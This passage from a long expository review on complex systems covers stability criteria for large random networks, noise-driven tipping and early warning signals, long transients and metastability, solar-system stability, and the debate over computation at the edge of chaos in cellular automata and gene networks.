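The first term pulls each variable back towards zero. The functions fᵢ are random but smooth, and they push the state in different directions in different places. The behaviour depends on the ratio m = d/(σ√(SC)), which is above 1 exactly when May's criterion holds. For m above 1, a large system has on average one equilibrium. For m below 1, the average number of equilibria grows as e^(SΣ), where

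Σ = (m² − 1)/2 − ln m

For the unstable example with 400 variables, m is 0.79 and Σ is 0.0475. A nonlinear system of this kind with the same m would have about 250 million equilibria on average.

Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2020), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, calculated how many of these equilibria are stable. They split the interactions into a part that moves the state downhill on a landscape and a part that makes it circulate. The downhill share, p, runs from 0 (pure circulation) to 1 (pure downhill motion). Unless the motion is entirely downhill, a typical system just past the threshold has a huge number of equilibria, none of them stable. If the interactions become stronger still, the average number of stable equilibria also becomes huge, except when the motion is pure circulation. At m = 0.79 this happens only if p is above about 0.86,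 and at m = 0.5 only if p is above about 0.65.

Increasing interaction strength can therefore destroy the single stable equilibrium, and increasing it further can produce a great many stable ones. A system in this last range would be locally stable once it had settled, but where it settled would depend on where it started. Even in this range, only a tiny fraction of the equilibria are stable.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The random functions must be Gaussian and have the same statistics everywhere in the state space. When the model is applied to an ecosystem, it assumes that every species would die out alone. Because p cannot be negative, the correlation between paired effects must be zero or positive. The model therefore excludes predator–prey networks, the most stable in Allesina and Tang's table. The counts are also averages, which a few systems with enormous numbers of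 equilibria can raise far above the typical value. Ben Arous and colleagues say it is still an open question how well their averages describe typical systems.

### When more species bring stability

In the calculations so far, d stays the same as species join. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024) showed in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* that a different rule for growth and competition can reverse the effect of size. In their model, each population grows at a rate x^α on its own. Each competitor j reduces the growth of species i by an amount proportional to xᵢ^β xⱼ^γ, and the coefficients of proportionality have mean μ and standard deviation σ.

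When α is greater than β, a larger number of species makes the equilibrium less stable, as May found. When α is less than β, more species make it more stable. If the species have similar abundances and compete with themselves as strongly as with others, the condition for stability is roughly

σ√S < (β − α)μS/γ

The left side is the random spread of the interactions, which grows with the square root of S. The right side is each population's tendency to return to equilibrium, which strengthens in proportion to S if β is greater than α. As the number of competitors rises, a population's abundance falls, and at low abundance its own growth restores it more strongly. In a large enough community, the right side therefore exceeds the left. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competing species, α equals β, so the right side is zero, which leaves a condition like May's.

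Mazzarisi and Smerlak cite evidence that populations of cells grow roughly as x^(3/4) and that a similar pattern appears in whole ecological communities, for reasons not yet known. If β equals 1, such communities would become more stable as they grew. But the model includes only pairwise competition and keeps μ and σ fixed as S increases. The reversal also holds only if the exponents differ little between species. In another common model type, where each species' growth depends on the combined pressure of all its competitors, Mazzarisi and Smerlak found that diversity always reduces stability. Measurements are needed to determine which rule holds in a given community.

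### Links that change over time

May's links stay fixed, whereas the effects of species or nerve cells on one another change with the seasons or with learning. Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026), in *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, let every link fluctuate at random around zero. The correlation time τ measures how long a link takes to lose most of its resemblance to its earlier value. With d = 1, the system becomes unstable when R = σ√(SC) reaches the smallest positive solution of

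J′₂τ(2τR) = 0

where J′₂τ is the derivative of a Bessel function, a standard wave-like function, of order 2τ.

This critical value of R is always above 1, and it rises as the links change faster. It is 1.18 for τ = 5, 1.33 for τ = 2 and 1.53 for τ = 1. The system of 400 species, with R = 1.26, is unstable if its links keep their values for about five recovery times, but stable if they keep them for two. Even when the system is stable, its Jacobian matrix has eigenvalues with positive real parts at every moment, but the directions in which disturbances grow keep changing, so no disturbance grows for long in any one direction.

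The formula is exact for the linear model, and it matched simulations of a simple neural network. For the Lotka–Volterra equations, Ferraro and colleagues relied on simulation. They ran two copies of a community with different starting populations but the same changing interactions, and checked whether the copies converged. The copies did converge in part of the range where the community would have been chaotic if its interactions had been fixed. Their populations never stopped fluctuating, but they no longer depended on their starting values.

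In the linear model every link averages to zero over time, so a species that helps another today is as likely as not to harm it later. Some real links never reverse in this way. Foxes, for example, always prey on rabbits. When a link changes only in strength, its average can still destabilise the system, and the gain in stability is probably smaller than the formula implies.

### Testing one system at a time

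Random matrices describe large collections of imaginary systems. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, instead uses a method that tests one particular Jacobian matrix, in which each species may have its own recovery rate. The method dates back to the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892. One looks for a measure of distance from equilibrium that shrinks along every path:

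V(y) = yᵀPy

Here P is a table of weights that makes V positive for every disturbance y. The linear system's equilibrium is stable exactly when some such P makes V always decrease, which means that MᵀP + PM has only negative eigenvalues. Computers can search for such a P efficiently.

The simplest choice gives every species the same weight, so V is the ordinary squared distance from equilibrium. Thorne splits the interactions into a symmetric part, the average of the two effects in each pair, and an antisymmetric part, half their difference. The antisymmetric part cancels out of the rate of change of V. If a predator gains exactly as much as its prey loses, their link moves the disturbance from one to the other without enlarging it. Only an imbalance between gain and loss can enlarge it, and the equilibrium is certainly stable if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is below the smallest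 recovery rate. This explains why predator–prey pairs help stability, without using random matrices.

The simple test is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the predator–prey version of the 400-species example, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is about 1.08, by the circular law's counterpart for symmetric matrices. This exceeds the recovery rate of 1, so the system fails the test even though it is stable. Some disturbances grow before dying out. Certifying the system's stability requires a different P.

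Thorne presents the method as a counter to the broad conclusion that large systems are unstable, but writes that it does not negate May's results. Like May's analysis, the method starts from an equilibrium and small disturbances. It can show that a given network of 400 species is stable, but Thorne does not prove what happens to a class of networks as S increases.

*Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem* (Patil and Meena, 2026) uses an even simpler test. An equilibrium is stable if every part's recovery rate exceeds the total strength of the links acting on it, regardless of their signs. The test is very conservative because it ignores all cancellation between links. In the stable example with 100 species, each species receives about ten links with an average strength of 0.16. Their total strength is about 1.6, which exceeds the recovery rate of 1, so the test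 cannot confirm that the system is stable.

The test is more informative for networks in which a few hubs have far more links than the other parts. Patil and Meena studied networks of 2,000 parts with an average of six links each, and found that the bound for the largest hub usually contained the eigenvalue that decides stability. In their model, a part's recovery rate and the strength of its links can both depend on how many links it has. A hub can remain stable if it recovers faster as it gains links. Otherwise, it may destabilise a network whose other parts would be stable.

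### Size with and without extra links

S appears in May's criterion only in the product SC, which is roughly the number of links each species receives. Increasing the worked example from 100 to 400 species at constant C also raises this number from 10 to 40. If each species had kept its 10 links, C would have fallen to 0.025 and the radius would have stayed at 0.63. The radius would also have stayed at 0.63 if C had remained at 0.1 and the typical strength σ had fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. In their model, Ferraro and colleagues make links weaker as the number of parts rises, so the threshold does not depend on size.

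With σ = 0.2 and d = 1, each species can receive up to 25 links of random sign. A network of a million species with 20 links each would have a radius of 0.89 and be stable by this criterion, provided that no species had far more links than the rest. Gardner had guessed that the share of missing links needed for stability might level off in large systems, and tried 90% as an example. If it did, the number of links per part could increase without limit. Under May's criterion, the share has to keep rising towards 100%, but only because the number of possible links grows faster than the number of parts.

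The theory therefore gives no reason to expect instability from size alone. The random networks become unstable when the total influence on each part increases without a matching increase in self-regulation or a pairing of effects that cancels it. A new species in a real community may compete with every species already there, or it may interact with only a few. Researchers can learn which is more common from experiments on microbes and records of food webs, but not from calculations with random matrices.

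## Mathematical theory: how steady behaviour can last and then end

A system that meets May's criterion can still leave its regime because random disturbances add up or conditions change. It can also behave steadily for a very long time in a region of its state space that contains no attractor. Models with one or two variables can show how most of this happens and whether an observer would get any warning.

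### Escape by noise

Take a landscape with two valleys, V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. The valley bottoms are at x = −1 and x = 1, and the ridge between them, at x = 0, is 0.25 higher. A ball in this landscape that also receives random knocks moves according to

dx = −V′(x)dt + s dW

The first term moves the ball downhill, dW stands for independent random knocks, and s is their strength. Near a valley bottom, a small displacement decays at rate 2, so it shrinks by about 86% in one time unit. The knocks keep the ball jiggling until enough of them push the same way to carry it over the ridge.

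Kramers' law gives the average wait. In one dimension, as Berglund explains in *Kramers' law* (2011), a review of its proofs, the wait is roughly

2π/√(V″(a)|V″(b)|) × exp(2ΔV/s²)

Here a is the valley bottom, b is the top of the ridge, ΔV is the height difference between them, and V″ is the curvature of the landscape. The curvatures in the example are 2 and −1, so the average wait is about 4.44 exp(0.5/s²). At s = 0.25 this is about 13,000 time units, and at s = 0.2 it is about 1.2 million. The ball's typical distance from the valley bottom is about 0.125 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so two records can look almost alike even though one regime lasts, on average, 90 times as long as the other.

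Individual waits vary widely around the average. Berglund outlines a proof that divides time into blocks. In each block the ball has the same small chance of leaving its valley, however long it has already been there. When the noise is weak, the waits therefore follow an exponential distribution, in which about 37% exceed the average and 5% exceed three times the average. At s = 0.25, a ball that has already spent 13,000 time units in its valley will stay another 13,000 on average, the same as a ball that has just arrived.

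This limits what we can infer from a steady record. If a regime ends at a constant rate and its average lifetime is below about T/3, the chance of an unbroken record of length T is less than 5%. A century without a shift therefore makes an average lifetime of less than 33 years implausible. But if the average lifetime were 33 years, the chance of a shift in the next decade would still be 26%.

Escape by noise gives no warning, because the stability of the state doesn't have to change beforehand. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts tipping points by their causes and calls this kind "intrinsically unpredictable". The time of escape is unpredictable, but anyone who knows the landscape and the noise can calculate the rate, and when the noise is weak the ball nearly always leaves over the lowest pass. For systems whose motion does not run downhill on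 a landscape, the theory still gives the exponential part of the average time to escape, but Berglund knew of no rigorous calculation of the factor that multiplies it.

### Losing an attractor

Conditions can also change until the attractor itself disappears. The simplest model of this is

dx/dt = r + x²

When r is negative, the system has a stable resting state at −√|r| and an unstable one at √|r|, which marks the edge of the basin. As r rises, the two states move towards each other, and at r = 0 they merge and vanish. This is a saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as conditions change. Once r is above zero, x increases without limit. A real system would instead move to another regime, as the clear lake does when enough fertiliser has built up.

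Small disturbances around the stable state die out at rate 2√|r|, which falls from 2 at r = −1 to 0.2 at r = −0.01 and reaches zero at the bifurcation. This effect is called critical slowing down. In a system with noise, slower recovery lets the effects of disturbances accumulate, so the variance, s²/(4√|r|), rises and successive measurements become more alike. Both changes can serve as early warning signals, although field records are needed to judge how well they work in real ecosystems.

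Slower recovery and a higher risk of escape are distinct. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show that near a bifurcation of this kind the recovery rate falls as the square root of the distance to the bifurcation, and the height of the ridge falls as the 3/2 power of that distance. In the model above, the ridge is (4/3)|r|^(3/2) high. The table uses this height in Kramers' law, with noise of strength 0.2.

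| r | Recovery rate | Typical fluctuation | Height of the ridge | Average wait before escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.36 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.288 | 9.4 million |
| −0.25 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.167 | 26,000 |
| −0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 560 |

From the first row to the last, recovery slows by a third and the fluctuations grow by less than a quarter, while the average wait falls by a factor of about 17,000. If r rises slowly, noise will probably end the regime well before r reaches zero, while the warning signals are still modest.

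### Missed warnings and false alarms

Even a strong signal may not show up in the quantity someone measures. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider an observer who records a mixture of two variables, one that is about to tip and one that is only noisy. Suppose the noisy variable accounts for 90% of the variance at the start, and the observer raises the alarm when the total variance has risen by half. By their formula, the alarm comes only when conditions have covered 97% of the distance to the bifurcation, compared with 56% without the noisy variable. An observer who overlooks the noisy variable also overestimates the remaining distance.

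The signals can also appear when the system is not about to tip. Chekroun and Lucarini analyse a model with two variables whose effects on each other become increasingly lopsided, while the rates at which disturbances eventually die out stay the same. Disturbances in this model grow before they die out, as they do in the predator–prey network that fails Thorne's simple test, and they grow more as the effects become more lopsided. The variance rises about a thousandfold and the correlation between successive measurements reaches 0.9997. These signals look more alarming than those of a system genuinely approaching a bifurcation, but the system has not lost any stability. Chekroun and Lucarini propose an index that compares the slowest recovery rate with the rate inferred from the variance. A value above 1 indicates this temporary growth.

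Critical slowing down is a real effect, and in the one-variable model it always comes before the bifurcation. But we can conclude little from its presence or absence in a record without knowing something about the system that produced it.

### Lingering where an attractor used to be

When r is slightly above zero, the equation dx/dt = r + x² has no resting state, yet x moves extremely slowly near zero because both terms are tiny there. The time it takes to pass through is about

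π/√r

At r = 0.0001 the passage takes 314 time units, and x spends 294 of them between −0.1 and 0.1. Making r a hundred times smaller makes the passage ten times longer. Researchers call the slow region a ghost attractor, or a ghost.

During the first half of the passage, while x is still negative, small disturbances continue to shrink. An observer who saw the system recover from a gentle push might conclude that the regime was stable, although it had already lost its attractor. The only sign of this loss is a drift of about 0.0001 per time unit at its slowest, which even weak noise would hide. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) points out that noise may also shorten the stay.

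A collapse can seem to have no cause when the cause lies far in the past. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* describes a simulated society that depends on its ecosystem. After passing a tipping point, the simulated system could appear stable for a long time and then collapse rapidly with no recent disturbance. This happened only in the version of the model in which species loss reduces the benefits people get from nature after a delay.

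A cycle can leave a ghost too. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Lorenz system, the chaotic model with three variables. When one parameter is set to 166.06, the system has a stable cycle. At 166.1 the cycle no longer exists, but the system still goes round almost periodically for long stretches, with chaotic bursts in between. The bursts repeatedly bring it back to the ghost, whereas x in the one-variable model passes its ghost only once.

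### Change that is too fast

A system can also fail to keep up with its surroundings even though its attractor never disappears. Ashwin and colleagues call this rate-induced tipping. One of their examples is

dx/dt = (x + h)² − μ

where h describes the conditions and μ is a positive constant. For any fixed h there is a stable resting state at x = −h − √μ, and the system recovers from small disturbances around it at rate 2√μ. Changing h moves the resting state but doesn't make it any less stable.

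Now let h rise at a steady speed v, and let y = x + h, so that y measures the state relative to the moving conditions. Then

dy/dt = y² − μ + v

This is the saddle-node bifurcation equation again, with v − μ in place of r. With μ = 1 and v = 0.5, y settles at −0.71 instead of −1, so the system follows its resting state with a constant lag of 0.29. If v is greater than 1, the system cannot keep up from any starting state. At v = 1.01, a system starting at rest stays close to the moving conditions for about 30 time units before it runs away. If the change in h stopped any time before y reached 1, the system would still return to rest.

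Ashwin and colleagues also show the effect in a simple model of the Earth's average ocean temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight. They changed the reflection settings smoothly from one set of values to another, and the warm climate remained a stable state throughout. The temperature returned to that state when the rate of change was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19. The model is much too simple to forecast the real climate, but it shows that a target for the final conditions may not be enough without a limit on how fast they change.

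In another of their examples, a system has only one attractor, to which it returns from every starting state, yet conditions that change too fast can still throw it into a large excursion. But they also describe systems that tip if conditions cross a threshold slowly and don't tip if the crossing is quick. This makes sense because a system can linger near a ghost for a long time, and conditions may return to safety before it leaves.

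Measurements of critical slowing down can miss rate-induced tipping. In the example with h, recovery under fixed conditions is just as fast at the start as when the system runs away. Ashwin and colleagues still expect the usual signals to work in cases like this one, which become an ordinary bifurcation when one follows the moving state. The system recovers towards the lagging state at rate 2√(μ − v), so recovery slows down if v rises slowly towards μ. If v suddenly rose past μ, a signal would have no time to build up.

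### When restoring the conditions is not enough

Suppose that the landscape with two valleys tilts as conditions change:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Suppose the system starts in the left valley with h = 0, and h rises slowly. The resting state moves from −1 to about −0.58, and when h passes 2/√27, or about 0.385, the left valley disappears and x jumps to about 1.15. Lowering h back to zero only moves x to 1, the bottom of the right valley. The system returns to the left valley only when h falls below −0.385, so its state depends on the path h has taken as well as its current value, which is called hysteresis.

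For h between −0.385 and 0.385, the regime depends on the system's history as well as on present conditions. The same can happen in dry regions where vegetation grows in patches. *Mechanisms causing the transition between spatial pattern long transients* explains that a slight fall in rainfall can turn such a landscape into bare soil, and that the patches may need more rain to return than they had when they vanished. Random disturbances could eventually restore the old regime without any change in conditions, but in the model at h = 0 and s = 0.25 this would take 13,000 time units on average.

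Critical slowing down also comes before the jump here, but a manager who saw only the slowing could not tell whether the coming change would be large or hard to reverse. In the logistic map, recovery also slows as r approaches 3, yet the alternation that begins there is slight at first and disappears when r is lowered back below 3.

### Transients that outlast observation

A transient is a system's behaviour before it reaches its attractor. Transients are short enough to ignore in many textbook examples, but Crutchfield and Kaneko (1988) argue in *Are Attractors Relevant to Turbulence?* that they matter in systems of many coupled parts spread out in space. Such a system can look turbulent for a time that grows faster than exponentially with its volume, even if each part on its own would repeat a simple cycle. They conclude that the attractor has no bearing on what anyone observes in a system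 of even moderate size.

Even if the transient only doubled with each added part, a system of 10 parts would take about 1,000 steps to settle, and one of 100 parts would take about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, that is about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A rough model shows why size can matter so much. Suppose the system settles only when every region happens to fall into a compatible pattern at the same moment. If each of n regions does so independently with probability p, they all do so with probability pⁿ.

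Transients do not always become much longer as a system gets larger. *Chaotic Traveling Waves in a Coupled Map Lattice* simulates a row of simple maps, each influenced by its neighbours, that eventually settle into travelling waves. When the maps were only moderately nonlinear, the length of the transient before they settled grew no faster than a power of the number of maps. Above a threshold of nonlinearity, it grew roughly exponentially, and the transient's statistics hardly changed while it lasted. In *Very long transients in globally coupled maps*, where every map influences every other, transients could exceed 3,000 steps, but their order of magnitude stayed the same while the number of maps varied almost a thousandfold. The effect of size therefore depends on how the parts are connected, much as it does in May's theory.

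A common source of long transients is a chaotic saddle, a set of states with chaotic motion and a few ways out. According to Rossi and colleagues, the time that a system starting near such a set takes to leave it follows an exponential distribution. As with the ball in the noisy valley, how long the behaviour has already lasted therefore does not help predict when it will end, even though no noise is present. Chekroun and Lucarini note that long chaotic transients can make it extremely hard to define any useful warning signal.

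Ecologists study long transients because field studies rarely last more than a few decades. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) classifies the mechanisms that produce them. Besides ghosts, these include the "crawl-by", in which a system passes close to an equilibrium that attracts it from some directions and repels it in others. If the system's distance from the path leading into that equilibrium starts at 10⁻⁶ and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 a year, it takes about 138 years to reach 1. The system looks settled for most of that time. The steady growth is a sign that it is departing, but the distance stays below 0.03 for the first hundred years.

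According to the review, managing ecosystems only by their long-term dynamics "can be seriously flawed" (quoted in Puget Sound Institute, 2018). This applies particularly to steady records. A fish stock that has stayed the same size for 50 years may be at an attractor, near a ghost or moving slowly past an unstable equilibrium, and these call for different decisions about how many fish to catch.

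### What metastability means in physics and neuroscience

Physicists call a regime metastable if it lasts a long time but eventually ends. Water cooled carefully to −10 °C can stay liquid for hours, until a large enough fragment of ice forms by chance and the water freezes. The standard model of metastability is a randomly knocked ball in a valley.

In neuroscience, "metastability" has several meanings, which Rossi and colleagues collected from the literature. Some researchers use it for changes between patterns of brain activity, some for shifts in how closely groups of nerve cells keep in step, and some for alternation between groups of cells working together and working separately. Researchers also disagree about whether the changes have to arise inside the brain or may follow a stimulus, and about whether the same regimes have to recur. A signal can vary a great deal without any pattern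 in it lasting long, so evidence that brain activity is metastable in the sense of being variable is not evidence that it contains long-lived regimes.

Rossi and colleagues propose that neuroscientists define metastable regimes as "long-lived but transient", which matches the term's use in physics. They associate each regime with a region of state space where the system, once inside, is very likely but not certain to stay. If the chance of staying is 0.999 at each step, the average stay is 1,000 steps. No general rule determines how high the chance has to be. EEG microstates, which are brief patterns of electrical activity measured on the scalp, last about a tenth of a second but still count as long-lived because the changes between them are much quicker. Calling a regime metastable therefore does not specify how many seconds or years it will last.

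This definition covers regimes with different causes. In one simulation, a regularly driven oscillator has a chaotic attractor made of two halves joined by a narrow connection. The state stays in one half for a long time and then crosses to the other, without noise and without leaving the attractor. Its record looks similar to that of the ball hopping between two noisy valleys, and in both the lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution. In another simulation, the state moves in a fixed order past three equilibria, each of which attracts it from some directions and repels it in others. Each visit lasts longer than the one before. An observer who has watched a few rounds can see this lengthening and predict which regime comes next.

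### The solar system

The planets offer a test on a much longer timescale, since astronomers know the equations and can simulate billions of years. The solar system has few parts and is not a typical example of complexity, but it shows how chaos and regular behaviour can go together. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that an error in the planets' positions grows tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years, so no single calculation can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit that far ahead.

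The shapes of the orbits are much more predictable. An orbit's shape is described by its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse becomes more elongated. In Laskar's simulations over billions of years, the eccentricities of Venus and the Earth drifted only moderately. Mars's could reach about 0.2, which is not enough for it to hit the Earth, and Mercury's reached 0.5. Laskar also constructed, one section at a time, a path on which Mercury collides with Venus.

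In 2009, Laskar and Gastineau simulated 2,501 possible futures to estimate how likely such an ending is. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports that 16 of them, or 0.6%, included a collision within 5 billion years. Mercury hit Venus in nine and the Sun in six, and Mars hit the Sun in one. The 2021 paper adds 10,560 solutions of a simpler model that averages over the planets' individual orbits, and 42 of these, or 0.4%, ended in a collision. The two methods give fairly similar results, and both imply a better than 98% chance that the inner planets will keep their present arrangement for as long again as they have already existed.

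Laskar and Gastineau also found that the Earth might collide with Venus after Mercury's orbit had become extremely elongated. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) questions whether their calculation followed Mercury's close encounters accurately enough. The Earth's orbit remained stable in all 1,600 of that paper's solutions, and the remaining planets' orbits were very stable after a collision between Mercury and Venus. With only 1,600 solutions, the true probability of the Earth's orbit becoming unstable could still be as high as about 0.2%.

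Almost all the confidence in the planets' future comes from knowing the equations that govern their motion, because their past record alone would support a much weaker conclusion. If collisions occurred at a constant rate, about 4.5 billion years without one would be compatible with an average lifetime of 1.5 billion years, which would mean a 96% chance of a collision in the next 5 billion. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed.

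A collision would probably be preceded by warning signs. *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022) describes simulations, some of which included weak disturbances from passing stars. Mercury collided with Venus in 24 of the simulations. Before every collision, the rate at which Mercury's orbit slowly turns had come to match a frequency set by Jupiter, and Mercury's eccentricity had risen. Astronomers could watch for both signs without measuring how quickly the planets recover from disturbances. In one simulation, Mercury escaped from the solar system in a way so complicated that the researchers could hardly work out what had happened, even afterwards.

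## Whether complex behaviour needs the edge of chaos

Some researchers have a different reason for thinking that complexity requires instability. They argue that a system can process information or adapt to its surroundings only near a critical point called the edge of chaos, which is the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour. Disturbances die out on one side of this boundary, so the system is reliable but rigid, and spread on the other, so it is flexible but unreliable.

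The edge-of-chaos argument may mean that systems can compute or adapt only at the edge, that the edge suits some tasks, or that many real systems happen to be near it. Only the first claim would make complex behaviour incompatible with lasting local stability, and finding many systems near the edge would not prove that claim.

### Langton's parameter and Packard's experiment

The idea took shape in work on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change state at the same time according to one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so each rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules. Some rules make every row uniform, some produce short repeating cycles, some produce patterns that look random, and a few produce long-lived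 local structures.

In 1990 Christopher Langton tried to place such rules on a single scale. His parameter λ (unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent, which has the same symbol) is the fraction of entries in the rule table that do not lead to a chosen resting state. If the resting state is 0 and the only other state is 1, λ is the fraction of entries that give 1. Langton sampled rules at random and found that, as λ rose from zero, typical behaviour changed from fixed patterns to short cycles, then to long and intricate transients, and finally to apparent randomness (described in Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993, *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*).

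Langton reasoned that computation needs both memory and communication. Frozen patterns store information without transmitting it, while random-looking patterns soon scramble the information they transmit. He therefore expected rules capable of complex computation to lie near the critical value of λ, where transients are longest.

But λ predicts only average behaviour, and rules with the same λ can behave very differently. Under one rule with λ = 1/2, each cell takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. Any block of two or more matching cells stays as it is, and the row freezes into stripes from almost any start. Under another rule with λ = 1/2, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Flipping one cell changes both its neighbours at the next step, and the difference keeps spreading. Langton claimed that λ works well only for larger sets of rules, so these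 two examples do not refute him. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that behaviour also varied widely at most values of λ in the larger sets that he and others sampled.

Norman Packard tested the idea in 1988 with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst, makes new ones by recombining and randomly altering the rest, and repeats. Packard's candidates were rules in which a cell's next state depends on seven cells, so each rule's table had 128 entries. The task was to turn the whole row into 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and into 0s otherwise. Information has to travel along the row because the correct answer depends on every cell, but each update uses only seven.

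After 100 generations, Packard's rules clustered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to 0.25 and 0.80, where he had located the change between order and chaos. He took this as evidence that evolution selects rules near the edge when a task requires complex computation.

### The failed replication

Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment 30 times. Each run had a population of 100 rules, which they tested on rings of 149 cells using 300 random starting patterns. A rule's score was the average share of cells that ended in the correct state. After 100 generations, the rules clustered around λ = 0.43 and λ = 0.57, with none near Packard's two values.

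The task favours rules with a λ near one half, because it treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule with a much lower λ turns most neighbourhoods into 0s, so it reduces the number of 1s in some rows where they are in the majority, and may give the wrong answer. Random variation also moves the population towards one half. A random rule table of 128 entries contains 64 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so about 95% of all possible rules have a λ between 0.41 and 0.59. When Mitchell and colleagues switched selection off, the population still drifted towards one half within about ten generations.

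Selection later moved each population's λ slightly above or below one half. Some runs produced rules that turned the row into 0s unless it contained a large block of 1s, which they enlarged until it filled the row. Other runs produced the same kind of rule with 0s and 1s swapped. Large blocks of 1s are more common when 1s are in the majority, so the first method usually works. It is safer with a λ slightly below one half, because the rule is then less likely to create a large block of 1s by accident. The swapped version is safer with a λ slightly above one half.

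The best evolved rules scored about 0.95, while a rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand scored about 0.98. The hand-designed rule has a λ of exactly one half, in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range, but it does not behave chaotically. Signals travel along the row for a while, and then the row settles into all 0s or all 1s. Both patterns are attractors, so a system can carry out a computation over long distances and still finish in a locally stable state.

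Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings and did not find out why his results differed. They suspected a feature of his algorithm that kept the population diverse, but adding a similar feature to theirs made little difference. Packard also did not report how well the rules in his two clusters performed, so those rules may not have been good at the task.

The replication removed the main experimental support for the hypothesis without refuting every version of it. A supporter could reply that λ is a poor measure and that the hand-designed rule, with its long transients and travelling signals, behaves as Langton expected of systems at the edge. But if every long and intricate transient counts as being at the edge, the claim that complex computation requires the edge is nearly true by definition. Random-looking behaviour also does not rule out computation. Mitchell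 and colleagues cite work by Hanson and Crutchfield, who filtered out the chaotic background of some automata and found organised moving structures.

The phrase "edge of chaos" has another technical meaning. *Self-organisation of complex dynamical systems* applies it to chemical systems whose cells come to rest when isolated but can oscillate or form patterns when coupled. These patterns can be stable, so a system at the edge in this sense need not be close to chaotic behaviour.

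### Kauffman's random networks

Stuart Kauffman approached the same boundary from biology. In 1969 he modelled the genes in a cell as a Boolean network with random connections and rules. Each gene is either on or off, and its next state depends on the present states of K genes. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) describes his suggestion that each cell type corresponds to a different dynamical state of the same network. This would explain how liver and skin cells can differ although they have the same genes.

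To test such a network for stability, one can flip a single gene and count how many genes differ at the next step. Suppose that each entry in a gene's rule is "on" with probability p. Flipping an input selects a different entry, and the two entries disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Each gene influences K genes on average, so the expected number of changes, called the average sensitivity, is

s = 2Kp(1 − p)

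In a very large random network, disturbances die out if s is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. As long as only a few genes have changed, the expected number of differences after n steps is sⁿ.

| Inputs per gene, K | Probability of "on", p | Average sensitivity, s | Genes changed after 10 steps | Total changes from one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 58 | no limit |
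| 3 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |

With three inputs per gene, changing p from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the network from chaos to order without changing any connections. As in May's criterion, the total number of parts does not appear in the condition for order. Extra links make the network less stable, but rules that nearly always give the same output can offset this.

Kauffman conjectured that real gene networks are critical. The case against chaotic networks is strong because, according to the textbook, a cell with one would take the lifetime of the universe to complete a single cycle. This leaves ordered and critical networks as possibilities. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, argues for critical networks on the grounds that they may offer the best compromise between robustness and responsiveness, but adds that it is not clear how evolution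 would bring networks to the critical point.

But an ordered network can also be responsive. With s = 0.96, a single flip leads to 25 changes on average, including the flip itself, before the disturbance disappears. The edge also doesn't have to be a single exact value. *The window at the edge of chaos in a simple model* (2007) presents a gene network in which a nonlinearity widens the edge into a range of settings, which would be easier for evolution to find.

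### Opposite conclusions from the same cell models

Biologists have built Boolean models of many cell processes, such as cell division, from laboratory evidence about which genes and proteins affect which. Daniels, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks*, measured the average sensitivity of 66 such models from the Cell Collective, a public database. The models had between 5 and 321 parts, and their sensitivities clustered around 1.

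Random networks with the same average number of inputs and the same average p were much more chaotic. One reason is that genes with many inputs tend to have lopsided rules. Suppose half the genes have one input and p = 0.5, while the other half have five inputs and p = 0.1. The average K is 3 and the average p(1 − p) is 0.17, so the formula gives a sensitivity of 1.02. But the two groups actually have sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7.

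Another reason is that a single input can often determine a gene's state. Suppose a gene is on only when A is present with B or C. When A is absent, B and C have no effect. Three of the eight possible input patterns turn this gene on, so p is 3/8 and the formula gives a sensitivity of 1.41, but the actual sensitivity is 1.25. Random networks that preserved both features came closer to the real models. Daniels and colleagues infer that evolution adjusts the interactions of individual genes so that the whole network is close to critical.

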